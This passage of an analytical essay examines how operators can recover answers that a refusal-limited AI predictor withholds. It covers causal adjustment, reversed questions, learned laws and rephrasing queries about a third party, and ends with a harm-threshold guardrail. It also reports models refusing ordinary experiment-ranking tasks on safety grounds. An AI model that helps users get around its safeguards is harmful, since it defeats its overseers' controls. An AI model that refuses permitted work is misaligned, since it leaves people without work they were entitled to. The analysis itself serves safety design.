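Aitken and colleagues place no restrictions on what people want, so their mathematics applies to the trader too. A calibrated forecast can't make the trader worse off on average and will often help. But they assume that each farmer's decisions affect only that farmer's payoff. The trader's decisions affect everyone who needs seed, so the proof that the forecast leaves nobody worse off no longer applies.

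The own-action rule would still make the scheme harder. The trader can't ask how much farmers will pay if someone buys all the seed in ten villages, or whether the government will step in, so the trader has to guess how other people will react. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has no such reactions to predict. The more a harmful plan depends on how people respond to it, the less a forecast of the background conditions will help.

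Publishing the forecast would help as well. If farmers receive the same warning of a dry spell, fewer of them will sow too early, and the trader may be left with unsold seed. The Indian forecasts reached millions of people, but someone who questions a general predictor in private may be the only person who sees the answer.

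## Working out a refused answer from permitted ones

An operator can ask many permitted questions and may be able to calculate a refused answer from the replies, even though knowing the weather doesn't tell the seed trader what buying up the seed would do. Every own-action query asks for an interventional prediction, so the interventional rule refuses everything the own-action rule refuses, and more. It is therefore the best rule to test, because any answer an operator can recover under it, they can also recover under the own-action rule.

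### Adjusting for what influenced the choice

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared 350 patients who had open surgery for kidney stones with another 350 who had a keyhole operation, in which a surgeon removes the stone through a small cut in the back. They counted a treatment as a success if, after three months, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 millimetres. *Causal Confirmation Measures* uses the same patients, split by stone size, as an example of confounding.

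| | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better for small stones and for large ones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It arises here because doctors used open surgery mainly for large stones, which are harder to treat.

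To find out how each operation would do if every patient had it, one can use the adjustment formula, where z stands for the size of the stone:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

The sum runs over the possible values of z. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so the success rates are

open surgery: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.83

keyhole operation: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.78.

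Adjustment almost exactly swaps the raw figures of 78% and 83%. The raw and adjusted figures differ only in how they weight the two sizes. *Observational-Interventional Bell Inequalities* (2024), a paper on causation in physics, gives both formulas. The associational one uses P(z | X), the mix of cases among those who had the treatment, and the interventional one uses P(z), the mix among everyone.

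An operator needs only five answers to calculate both refused numbers: the four success rates by size and the share of patients with small stones. The interventional rule permits all five because they describe what happened to past patients.

The formula is valid only if z accounts for every common cause of the treatment and the outcome and includes nothing that the treatment affects. If doctors had also tended to choose open surgery for fitter patients, 83% and 78% would still be wrong. Each group must also contain patients who had each treatment.

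In practice, a decision and its outcome often have many common causes. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics divide patients into more than a million groups, most of which would be empty in any hospital's records. A good predictor could still estimate the success rate in an empty group from its theories about the disease. The operator wouldn't have to ask about every group, either. They could describe 1,000 patients picked at random, ask how often patients similar to each one recovered after open surgery, and average the answers. The sampling error would typically be below two percentage points.

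A single case requires no averaging if the context z already describes every common cause of X and Y, because P(Y | X, z) and P(Y | do(X), z) are then equal. Suppose the farmer's query mentions everything that leads farmers to choose one watering schedule over another. Of the matching farms with a sensor, 70% reached nine tonnes, so 0.7 is also the answer the system refused to give the farmer.

An operator who can't list the common causes can sometimes still narrow the answer down. Suppose a government gives vouchers for soil sensors to half the farms in a region, chosen at random (the figures are made up). Without a voucher, nobody buys a sensor, and 40% of farms reach the target of nine tonnes. With a voucher, 90% of farms use a sensor, and 63% both use one and reach the target. If all the farms with vouchers had used a sensor, between 63% and 73% would have reached the target, because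 the remaining 10% might all have missed it or all have reached it. Even the lower limit is well above 40%, so the sensor is worth having. This reasoning requires that a voucher affect the yield only by getting farmers to use a sensor, but the operator doesn't need to know why some farmers ignored the voucher. *Observational-Interventional Bell Inequalities* gives the general form of such limits.

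### Asking the question backwards

Randomised trials make a refused answer even easier to work out, because the share of patients who recovered in each group already estimates what the treatment does. Designers could try to prevent this by refusing every question about an outcome given an action, even for past cases, but an operator could then ask about the action given the outcome.

Suppose researchers assigned three fertilisers at random to equal numbers of fields. The operator asks which fertiliser the high-yielding fields had received, and learns that 20% had received A, 30% B and 50% C. Bayes' rule relates these shares to the success rates:

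P(fertiliser | high yield) = P(high yield | fertiliser) × P(fertiliser) / P(high yield)

Each fertiliser went to a third of the fields, so the success rates must be in the same ratio as the shares, 2 to 3 to 5. Because the fertilisers were assigned at random, the success rates are also interventional predictions. The operator now knows that C is the best of the three and that a field is 2.5 times as likely to have a high yield with C as with A. If the operator also learns that 40% of all the fields had high yields, they can calculate that the rates are 24% for A, 36% for B and 60% for C.

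The groups don't have to be the same size, since one can divide each fertiliser's share of the successes by its share of all the fields. Random assignment matters more than equal size. Without it, a reversed question can favour the wrong treatment, as it does for the kidney patients. The two treatment groups were the same size, and the keyhole operation accounted for 51% of the successes, but open surgery was the better treatment. Asking the reversed question separately for each stone size gives the right answer. Open surgery accounts for 24.4% of the patients with small stones but 25.7% of the successes, and for 76.7% of the patients with large stones but 77.7% of the successes.

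Refusing reversed questions as well wouldn't be enough. An operator could ask how many fields received C, and how many both received C and had a high yield, then divide one number by the other. To prevent this, the system would have to withhold every statistic that mentions both an action and an outcome, which would rule out most of what medical researchers publish. (The rule against questions about agents might block a question about what a particular farmer did, but hardly a count of fields in an old trial.)

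### Being told the law

An operator who knows how something works can calculate the effects of acting on it without statistics. The battery charger described earlier made 3,840 predictions an hour, all from one equation that gives the change in temperature for any current. Someone who learns that equation can make the predictions on a laptop without querying the system. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that people who have worked out the mechanisms, as physicists often have, can compute any causal answer from them.

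Under a strict version of the interventional rule, the predictor would refuse to state the equation, since the equation describes how current affects temperature. But the operator could ask what the battery's electrical resistance is and how quickly it loses heat. These are physical properties, and physics textbooks explain how to combine them.

The operator has to know which equation describes the battery, and a good fit to the data is not enough to show this. The charger's logs would also fit an equation that predicts the current from the temperature, but that equation describes the controller.

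### What observations can't settle

The best defence of refusal is based on the need for causal knowledge that the permitted numbers don't supply. All of these calculations relied on knowing that stone size influenced the choice of operation, that chance decided who got a voucher or a fertiliser, or that an equation was a law. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that an operator needs such knowledge.

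The theorem concerns structural causal models, which have one equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable's value in terms of its causes and some random background factors. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about a model into three layers: associational, interventional and counterfactual. Someone who has the complete equations can answer questions in all three, but the theorem is about someone who has only the answers from a lower layer.

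A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if the lower-layer answers determine the higher-layer ones, meaning that every model that matches the true model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, this almost never happens. If a model is picked at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that any of its layers collapses is zero. The interventional layer never collapses to the associational one, because for every model there is another that gives the same answer to every associational question but a different answer to some interventional one.

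Part of the proof uses the fact that a single hidden cause could produce any pattern of observations. Suppose some hidden feature of each kidney patient determined the size of the stone, the choice of operation and the result. Every percentage in the table would be the same, but changing the operation would make no difference. The success rate would be 80% whichever operation everyone was given, since 562 of the 700 treatments succeeded.

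The raw figures could also be the right ones. Suppose the rows of the table recorded whether the patient avoided an infection after the operation, instead of the size of the stone. Infection would then be one way open surgery does harm, and adjusting for it would hide that harm.

| What the operator assumes | Success if everyone has open surgery | Success if everyone has the keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
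| The row variable influenced the choice of operation | 83% | 78% |
| A hidden feature determined everything | 80% | 80% |
| The operation influenced the row variable | 78% | 83% |

(The first and last lines also assume there are no other common causes.) An operator who has all the counts but doesn't know what caused what can't tell which line is right, or even which operation is better.

The absence of a correlation, like its presence, doesn't establish whether an action has an effect. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of all patients take a drug, and the recovery rate is 50% both among those who take it and among those who don't. The drug may be useless, or it may be that the quarter of patients who neither took it nor recovered would all have recovered with it. In that case, giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

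Recent work starts from the same limit. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models that fit the same history but predict different results for an intervention. Hospital records mix the patient's physical condition with the way each hospital provides care, as the pneumonia records did with asthma, and *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) concludes that the records alone may not be enough to separate the two.

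Even with the theorem, permitted answers can narrow down a refused one. Of the 700 kidney patients, 273 had successful open surgery and 350 never had open surgery, so if everyone had it, the success rate would be between 39% and 89%, whatever the causes. The range is as wide as the share of people who didn't take the action. If 95% of farms already use a sensor, an operator can work out the success rate if every farm used it to within five percentage points, without any causal knowledge. For an action nobody has tried, the range is 0 to 100%, so refusal has the theorem's full protection.

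The theorem also doesn't protect a refused answer from questions in a higher layer. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states that counterfactual facts determine interventional ones, which in turn determine associational ones. This is a problem for the own-action rule, which allows questions about what would have happened in the past. Suppose half of all farms used a sensor last year and 80% of them reached nine tonnes. The operator asks what share of the other farms would have reached nine tonnes with a sensor, and the answer is 60%. The average of the two figures is 70%, which is the interventional prediction for all the farms. The interventional rule would refuse the question about the other farms.

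### Where the causal assumptions come from

Bareinboim and colleagues warn that their theorem doesn't prove causal inference impossible in general. Researchers routinely infer causes from observations, but they have to add assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) also say in *Causal Inference* that the subject needs assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. So the refused answers are safe only from operators who can't get those assumptions.

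Some of the assumptions are easy to establish. A surgeon knows that doctors examine a stone before they choose an operation, so the choice can't have caused what they found. A question about which came first is purely historical, so even a strict interventional rule would allow it. The order of events doesn't rule out hidden common causes, but an operator could also ask what the hospital's written guidelines told doctors to consider.

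For less familiar subjects, operators would depend on the predictor, which is meant to explain things. In the 2026 design for Scientist AI, the Explainer component proposes statements that might account for an answer, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. The system can return these statements along with its numerical answer, and Bengio and colleagues compare them to a proof sketch. If an operator asked why the keyhole operation had the higher success rate, the statements might include "doctors used open surgery mainly for large stones" and "large stones are harder to clear". The operator would need those two statements to choose the first line of the table.

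People also turn explanations into plans without statistics, as the builder of the next footbridge might. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes research on pilots' reports of near-accidents. One pilot wrote that they wouldn't have tried to land if they had understood the controller, and decided to always repeat spoken instructions back.

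An explanation can change what an operator should do with the permitted numbers. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which 25% of patients would survive if everyone took a drug, and 40% would survive if nobody did. The interventional rule would release two other figures that make the drug look excellent: 74% of patients who take it survive, against 32% of those who don't. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors give it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example occurs only in people with the resistance. An operator who doesn't know this may give the drug to everybody, but one who does can adjust for blood pressure and calculate the 25% and the 40% from permitted answers.

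The designers could make the predictor refuse to give explanations too, but people would then lose some interesting answers and be misled by more of the permitted ones. For example, the 5% risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma could mislead people if it came without an explanation.

The system would also have to stop comparing scientific theories, because an operator who learns that one theory is 99% likely can use it to calculate the consequences of an action. Bengio and colleagues treat each causal model as a statement that can be true or false, and note that they could extend the predictor's language to allow queries about such models. Refusing those queries would mean refusing to say how likely a theory is given the data, which is one of the central questions in science.

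Explanations are also part of the safety case. Bengio and colleagues expect that if the predictor's reasoning relied on a hidden aim that it could put into words, the aim would appear in the Explainer's statements, where people could find it. The scaffold could preserve this check by showing the statements to auditors but not to operators. Operators would then have to trust numbers they couldn't examine, and they would still have their own causal knowledge.

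Refusal is therefore most effective where nobody understands the causes and few people have tried the action, which is also where scientists would most want to ask.

### A video model that learned to plan

In principle, then, a lot of observation and a little causal information could be enough for planning. Robotics offers some evidence of how little causal information is needed. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video, and the model learned to predict a numerical summary of what was missing. The videos showed many people doing things, but the actions weren't labelled. The team points out that the model's predictions don't directly account for the effects of an agent's actions.

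They then kept the encoder, the part of the model that turns video into summaries, and trained a new predictor on top of it. This predictor takes a robot arm's movement as an input and predicts the summary of the next frame. They trained it on less than 62 hours of video of an arm that people steered by remote control, along with a record of the arm's position. That is roughly one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of ordinary video.

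The adapted model, V-JEPA 2-AC, plans in much the same way as the farmer:

1. People give the system a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place.
2. A program generates 800 candidate movements, and the model predicts the result of each.
3. The program keeps the candidates whose results are closest to the goal and generates new ones like them, for ten rounds in all.
4. The arm makes the chosen movement, a camera records the new situation, and the process starts again.

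Each movement took about 16 seconds to plan. The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The arms always reached a target position. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. A rival system that imitated recorded robot movements succeeded in 15% of the cup trials and 10% of the box trials.

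The same conversion worked less well with another model. Assran and colleagues used the same robot data to adapt Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. The adapted model reached the target position in 80% of trials but never moved a cup or a box to the right place. It also took four minutes per movement, although it evaluated only a tenth as many candidates.

V-JEPA 2-AC needed people to supply pictures of the intermediate steps for the cup and box tasks, and the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. These tasks are also far simpler than planning in a world of people and companies. Still, *World Models* (2026), a survey, singles out the conversion of a model trained only on observation into one that could plan.

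This is fairly strong evidence about what people can do with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The team used the encoder's internal summaries, about 360,000 numbers for each frame. The result suggests that leaving actions out of the training data would not stop people who had the weights from building a planner. With Scientist AI they would have even less to do, since they could leave out the scaffold that refuses the queries.

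The study by Assran and colleagues is much weaker evidence about a system that only answers questions. An operator who receives only a probability or "no prediction" for each question can't attach a new predictor to the system's internal summaries. The study didn't test whether anyone could build a planner from released answers alone.

A more modest way to combine permitted answers with a few experiments is to use forecasts to reduce the size of the experiments. Suppose yields vary between fields with a standard deviation of two tonnes per hectare, and a farming company wants to detect a difference of one tonne between two watering schedules. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 63 fields for each schedule. But the company could also ask the predictor what each field would normally yield, and compare each harvest with its forecast. If the forecasts account for three quarters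 of the variation, the remaining standard deviation is one tonne, and about 16 fields per schedule are enough. The predictor has then reduced the number of fields needed by about three quarters without answering any question about the effect of watering.

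## Asking the same question about someone else

An operator needs several permitted answers and some knowledge of causes to recover a refused answer by adjustment. The own-action rule allows a much simpler method, because people can still ask what would happen if someone else took the action. A farmer who gets "no prediction" about their own field can describe a stranger's field with the same soil, seed, planting date and weather, and ask whether it would reach nine tonnes if the stranger watered by soil sensor. If the predictor returns 0.7, the farmer has the number that the scaffold withheld.

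The argument that this works in general has four premises:

1. Consistency: an honest predictor gives equivalent statements the same probability.
2. Circumstances: the result of an action depends on who takes it only through circumstances that a query can describe.
3. Self-knowledge: the asker knows what those circumstances are in their own case.
4. Permission: the system answers third-party queries.

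If all four are true, the asker can always get the refused answer. With z for the circumstances, the circumstances premise says that

P(Y | do(X), z, the asker acts) = P(Y | do(X), z, someone else acts).

Self-knowledge lets the asker fill in z, permission means the system will answer the question about someone else, and consistency means the answer won't depend on the wording.

The design of Scientist AI supports the circumstances premise. Bengio and colleagues use causal models in which each variable's value follows from its causes and some random noise. They also require every future event to share its mechanism with some past event, just as the same laws of physics apply at all times and places. The farmer's name doesn't affect how maize grows. If the same causes act on two fields, only noise can make the yields differ, so both fields have the same probability of reaching nine tonnes.

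### What the word "I" adds

Even if the two questions have the same answer, people still need the word "I", and philosophers have studied what it contributes. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell them about the mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, until he realised that the sugar was coming from his own cart.

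Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". No name or description can replace the "I" in explaining why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain it only if he also believed "I am John Perry". Words like "I", "here" and "now" are called indexicals, and what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls the "I" in his belief an essential indexical.

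In another of Perry's examples, two lost campers trust the same guidebook. They could agree about every sentence in it and still disagree about where they are.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Lewis concludes that knowing which person one is differs from knowing what the world is like, and that science supplies only the second. He compares science to a portable map, which is incomplete because it has no dot marking the reader's location, but which doesn't misrepresent the countryside.

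A predictor's answers are like that map. The predictor can estimate that a field with a certain soil has a 0.7 chance of reaching nine tonnes under the sensor schedule. The own-action rule stops it from connecting this estimate to the farmer's own field, but the farmer can make the connection because they know from walking across the field that it has that soil.

The predictor couldn't use a bare "I" or "my". Bengio and colleagues require each statement to be true or false, and whether "My field will reach nine tonnes" is true depends on which farmer says it. Someone has to replace "my field" with a name or a description before the predictor can answer. The farmer therefore needs much the same description for the refused question as for the permitted one.

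Some philosophers deny that indexicals raise any special problem. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes Cappelen and Dever, who set out to show that the entire topic is an illusion, and sides with Perry against them. The rephrasing argument doesn't depend on who is right. If "I" adds nothing special to a belief, refusing questions that contain the word withholds even less.

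### A predictor with no record of who is asking

The predictor keeps no memory between queries, a property that Bengio and colleagues call statelessness. If a farmer and a historian send it the same words, it returns the same number to both. The scaffold must therefore apply any rule that depends on whose action a question is about, and it needs another source of information about what the asker can do.

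Statelessness also limits how useful the refused answer would have been. The predictor's only information about the asker is what the query contains and anything in its training data about a person or organisation the query names. The training data probably include very little about an ordinary farm, so an answer about "my field" would be no more precise than one about a stranger's field with the same description.

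### How careless rephrasing goes wrong

An asker who describes the wrong "someone else" can get a badly misleading answer. Suppose a laboratory is considering a new additive for its test batteries (all figures are made up). The additive works in 90% of well-equipped laboratories, which have a room with very dry air, and in 50% of the others. Half of all laboratories are well equipped, but these make up three quarters of the additive's users because they have been keener to try it. The laboratory that is asking has no dry room.

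| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How often does the additive succeed in laboratories that chose to use it? | 80% |
| How often would it succeed if someone assigned it to laboratories at random? | 70% |
| How often would it succeed if someone assigned it at random to laboratories without a dry room? | 50% |

The 80% is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, and the 70% is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5. Only the 50% applies to this laboratory. If its present additive succeeds 60% of the time, the laboratory would switch to something worse if it relied on either of the higher figures.

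The drop from 80% to 70% comes from removing confounding, since a dry room makes a laboratory more likely both to try the additive and to succeed with it. An ordinarily worded question can reintroduce the confounding without the asker noticing. If someone asks, "Another laboratory is using this additive, so will it succeed?", the predictor may reasonably treat the laboratory's choice as evidence that it has a dry room. The asker can prevent this by adding that a coin toss decided which additive the laboratory would use.

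Random assignment gives the right answer for an average laboratory, but this one is worse equipped than average. To get from 70% to 50%, the asker has to describe its circumstances. Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed a theory of when researchers can carry the result of an experiment over to a different population, which they call transporting it. In the simplest case, the formula is

P\*(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | do(X), z) × P\*(z),

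where the asterisk marks the new population. This looks like the adjustment formula used for the kidney operations, but the weights come from the place where people will use the result. A company with ten laboratories, two of which have dry rooms, should expect the additive to succeed in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58% of them. For a single laboratory that knows it has no dry room, the sum reduces to one term, 50%.

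The description must include every circumstance that affects how well the additive works and differs between the asker and the laboratories in the experiment. If the additive also fails with a particular salt, and the asker uses that salt without mentioning it, 50% is too high, however well the experimenters randomised. Someone could learn about the salt by asking a predictor with a good theory of the additive why the additive sometimes fails.

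### Predicting other people's experiments

Scientists have good reasons to ask about other people's actions, and several groups have tested how well language models answer. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how such people would respond to each experiment's materials, then predicted the effects by comparing the simulated answers between experimental groups. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, and human forecasters did no better.

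The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public at GPT-4's training cutoff, but the model consistently overestimated the size of the effects. That would be a problem for a researcher deciding how many participants to recruit, but it matters less to someone choosing the most persuasive of several messages, who only needs to know how they rank. The paper lists choosing interventions as one use of such predictions and misuse as one of the risks.

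Accuracy has depended heavily on the model. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

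Field experiments test how people behave in ordinary life rather than in a survey. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the results of 276 economics field experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested newer models on economics studies, nearly all of them randomised. The models had no web access and received only the plans researchers registered in advance. For 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies). Predicting the average effect found in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082.

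Vivalt's paper also gives a rough measure of the error from applying results elsewhere without adjusting for circumstances. In an older collection of studies of development programmes, Vivalt predicted each result from other studies of the same programme and outcome, such as the effect of cash payments on school enrolment. The median error was 0.093. The two collections differ too much for a strict comparison, but the figures suggest that a model with a description of the new study can do better than an average of similar studies. Forecasts were also more accurate when study plans were longer. This may be because describing the circumstances helps, but researchers who write long plans may differ in other ways too.

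Models can predict average effects well and still be poor at predicting how those effects depend on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments using GPT-4 in place of people. They recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. The additive's need for a dry room is an interaction, and the laboratory would have to rely on the predictor to get it right. GPT-4 is now an old model, and training on earlier experiments can help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual answers from past experiments, which improved the models' predictions for entirely new studies.

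Results in the natural sciences are more mixed. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from 200 summaries of recent articles. Each summary came in two versions, one with the real result and one with an altered result. Fifteen models picked the real version 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. The models were right more often when they were more confident. But the task is easier than forecasting, because the correct result is always one of the two options.

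*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test of 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some questions required a number or a written prediction. Models got 14–26% right and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on the most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they considered the question. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

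Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, gave newer models up to eight hours per task, with web access and a computer for running simulations. The models had to rank experiments by their results, for example 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differed only in one additive. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0, the best set-up averaged 0.478 on the 100 public tasks and the worst 0.227. The team chose most of these tasks partly for their difficulty, so a laboratory's everyday questions may be easier. Twelve of the thirteen set-ups did significantly better than chance on another 16 tasks, which used unpublished experiments, including some on battery electrolytes. The models' rankings agreed more with one another than with the measurements, which suggests that the models share some mistaken assumptions.

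Asking about someone else gets around the refusal even when the predictor is inaccurate. If it is bad at forecasting what an additive will do in someone else's laboratory, it will be equally bad at forecasting what the additive will do in the user's. The rephrased question therefore gets the same answer, errors included, that the system would have given the user without the rule.

### How well the premises hold

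Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice their predictor will never be perfectly consistent. They suggest testing whether its answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question. But an operator comparing options can tolerate some inconsistency. If rewording moved each of the farmer's three probabilities (0.2, 0.5 and 0.7) by up to five percentage points, the ranking wouldn't change. Two schedules with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.72 might swap places, but the farmer would lose little by choosing the worse one.

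The predictor's refusals may be less consistent than its predictions, since deployed language models sometimes refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another.

Designers could try to break the consistency premise by having the scaffold distort answers about people who resemble the asker. The system would then no longer be honest, and it would mislead an agronomist who really was asking about someone else's farm.

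The self-knowledge premise is often false, but this helps the rule less than one might expect. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 30% chance that its air is dry enough. It can weight the two answers by that chance, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 62%. A stateless predictor with no other information about the laboratory would have had to average in the same way to answer the refused question. The laboratory can also measure the humidity once it knows that humidity matters.

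Rejecting the permission premise would close the route but make the system much less useful. A system that refused every third-party query would have to refuse all the questions in the studies of other people's experiments. It could no longer tell a scientist who doubts a surprising result how likely that result was in advance, and such estimates are one way to decide which experiments to repeat. A strict ban would also cover much of the scientific literature, because a paper on kidney stones, for example, reports what happened when other people operated. If past experiments were exempt, users could again do the calculations from trial results.

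Tu and colleagues give some idea of how much work a broad refusal can block. Their tasks only involved ranking experiments that other people had already carried out. Yet two of the models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, refused on safety grounds in more than half of their runs, usually when the task came from chemistry, biology or medicine. The team could compare the other eleven set-ups on 94 of the 116 tasks, but all thirteen on only 28. These refusals were unrelated to the own-action rule, but a ban on third-party queries would cover the same kind of question.

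A narrower ban might cover only the kinds of action the asker could also take. A kidney surgeon could then ask about bridges but not about anyone's kidney operations, so the system would be least useful to people in their own field.

The scaffold could instead refuse when the person in the question resembles the asker too closely, but it would need a threshold. Suppose the farmer's soil is 30% clay and the scaffold refuses questions about fields with 28–32% clay. The farmer could ask about fields with 25% and 35% clay and estimate a figure between the two answers. A wider band would make this estimate less accurate, but it would also refuse more questions from people who are asking about someone else. An adviser who visits similar farms all week would often be refused.

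Fornasiere and colleagues suggest banning questions about agents. The ban would block the related question of what an expert would do "in my position", but not a question about what an additive would do to a battery in another laboratory, because that answer describes the battery and not the people.

### Situations that only one asker is in

The circumstances premise is weakest when the asker's situation is unique. Suppose a government wants to know whether a petrol tax would cut emissions by 5%. It asks about "a country" with a certain population, income and number of cars. Twenty countries fit that description, and the predictor gives a 60% chance (the figures are made up). But the description omits that this government has a fragile coalition, faces an election in eight months and has already withdrawn one fuel tax after protests. If companies expect it to withdraw this tax too, they won't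 buy cleaner lorries, and the true chance may be only 25%.

Once the government adds those details, only one country fits the description, so the scaffold can recognise the asker and refuse. If the government leaves them out, it gets an answer about countries that differ from its own in ways that matter. A farmer can include every detail that affects the yield without being identified, because thousands of other farms may share them. But the details that identify a government are often the ones that determine how people will react.

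Even then, the rule only stops the government from asking. An economist with no power to set taxes can ask about the same government by name, because the question is then about a third party. Economists routinely study such questions, and many publish their answers. Officials could still read those answers even if an identity check kept government staff from asking. The rule hinders the government more if it wants to keep its plan secret, because it then can't request the study and may have to wait for someone else to think of it.

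The same distinction weakens one protection the rule seemed to offer against the seed trader. The trader can't ask what farmers in ten particular villages would pay if the trader bought up all their seed, but can ask the same question about another trader and ten similar villages in the next district. The plan depends on how people react, not on who the trader is. The farmers there grow the same crops and have the same need to sow again, and the same government would decide whether to step in.

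The own-action rule therefore still partly restricts an actor whose identity affects the outcome, such as a government, a central bank or a company that dominates its market, especially if it is acting in secret. Some of the plans that most worry AI safety researchers may involve such actors. The rule barely restricts users where nature determines the result, as with crops, drugs, batteries and beams, or where people would react the same way to any similar person.

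The refusal also fails to protect information about the consequences of actions that nobody has tried. An operator can't calculate these consequences from past records, but can learn them by asking about a third party, because the predictor does the causal reasoning. For example, an engineer who has designed a new type of beam can ask whether it would hold if another firm built it.

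## Withholding answers by expected harm or by who is asking

The own-action rule is easy to get around because it depends on whose action a question describes, which affects neither how the maize grows nor what harm the answer might do. A scaffold could instead withhold answers based on their expected harm or on who would receive them. Under either approach, the farmer could ask about their own field, and a planner would gain nothing by asking about a stranger's.

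### How the harm rule works

The designers begin by choosing a harmful event, H. When the predictor has produced an answer, q, the scaffold asks it how likely H is if the answer goes out, and how likely H is if the user gets "no prediction" instead. Bengio and colleagues compare the two probabilities using log-odds. An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), and its log-odds, written logit(p), are the natural logarithm of those odds. The increase in harm is

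increase = logit P(H | c, do(release q)) − logit P(H | c, do(withhold q)),

where c is the context, which normally includes the user's query and can include earlier ones. A negative result counts as zero. The scaffold withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold, α.

Suppose H has a probability of 0.002 if the scaffold releases the answer and 0.001 if it doesn't. The log-odds are about −6.21 and −6.91, so releasing the answer raises them by about 0.69. The scaffold would withhold the answer if the threshold were 0.5 but release it if the threshold were 1. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a number, but they want designers to choose a cautious one because the predictor's estimates may be wrong.

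When H is unlikely, log-odds mainly reflect proportional changes. Doubling the risk from one in a million to two in a million also increases the log-odds by 0.69, while raising it from 30% to 40% increases them by only 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the answer that adds one chance in a million and release the one that adds ten percentage points. That may be reasonable for catastrophes, which are very unlikely, but it is strange for common harms. The paper also sets a floor for the probabilities to avoid infinite log-odds, so changes below the floor have no effect. If the floor were one in 10,000, the system would treat one in a million and two in a million as equal and release the answer.

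### Why the safety check needs interventional answers

Both probabilities in the formula are interventional predictions, as the "do" in each indicates. For the scaffold they are also own-action queries, because releasing an answer is an action the scaffold can take. If the own-action rule applied to the scaffold too, the guardrail would get "no prediction" whenever it tried to estimate a risk.

The predictor must also consider what happens after it releases the answers. Suppose H is the event that a well shared with the neighbours runs dry, and the farmer has asked about 1,000 watering sequences. To estimate the risk of releasing the answers, the predictor must forecast which sequence the farmer will choose after reading them and what that sequence will do to the well. The guardrail therefore depends on forecasting the kind of consequences that the own-action rule is meant to keep from the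 farmer.

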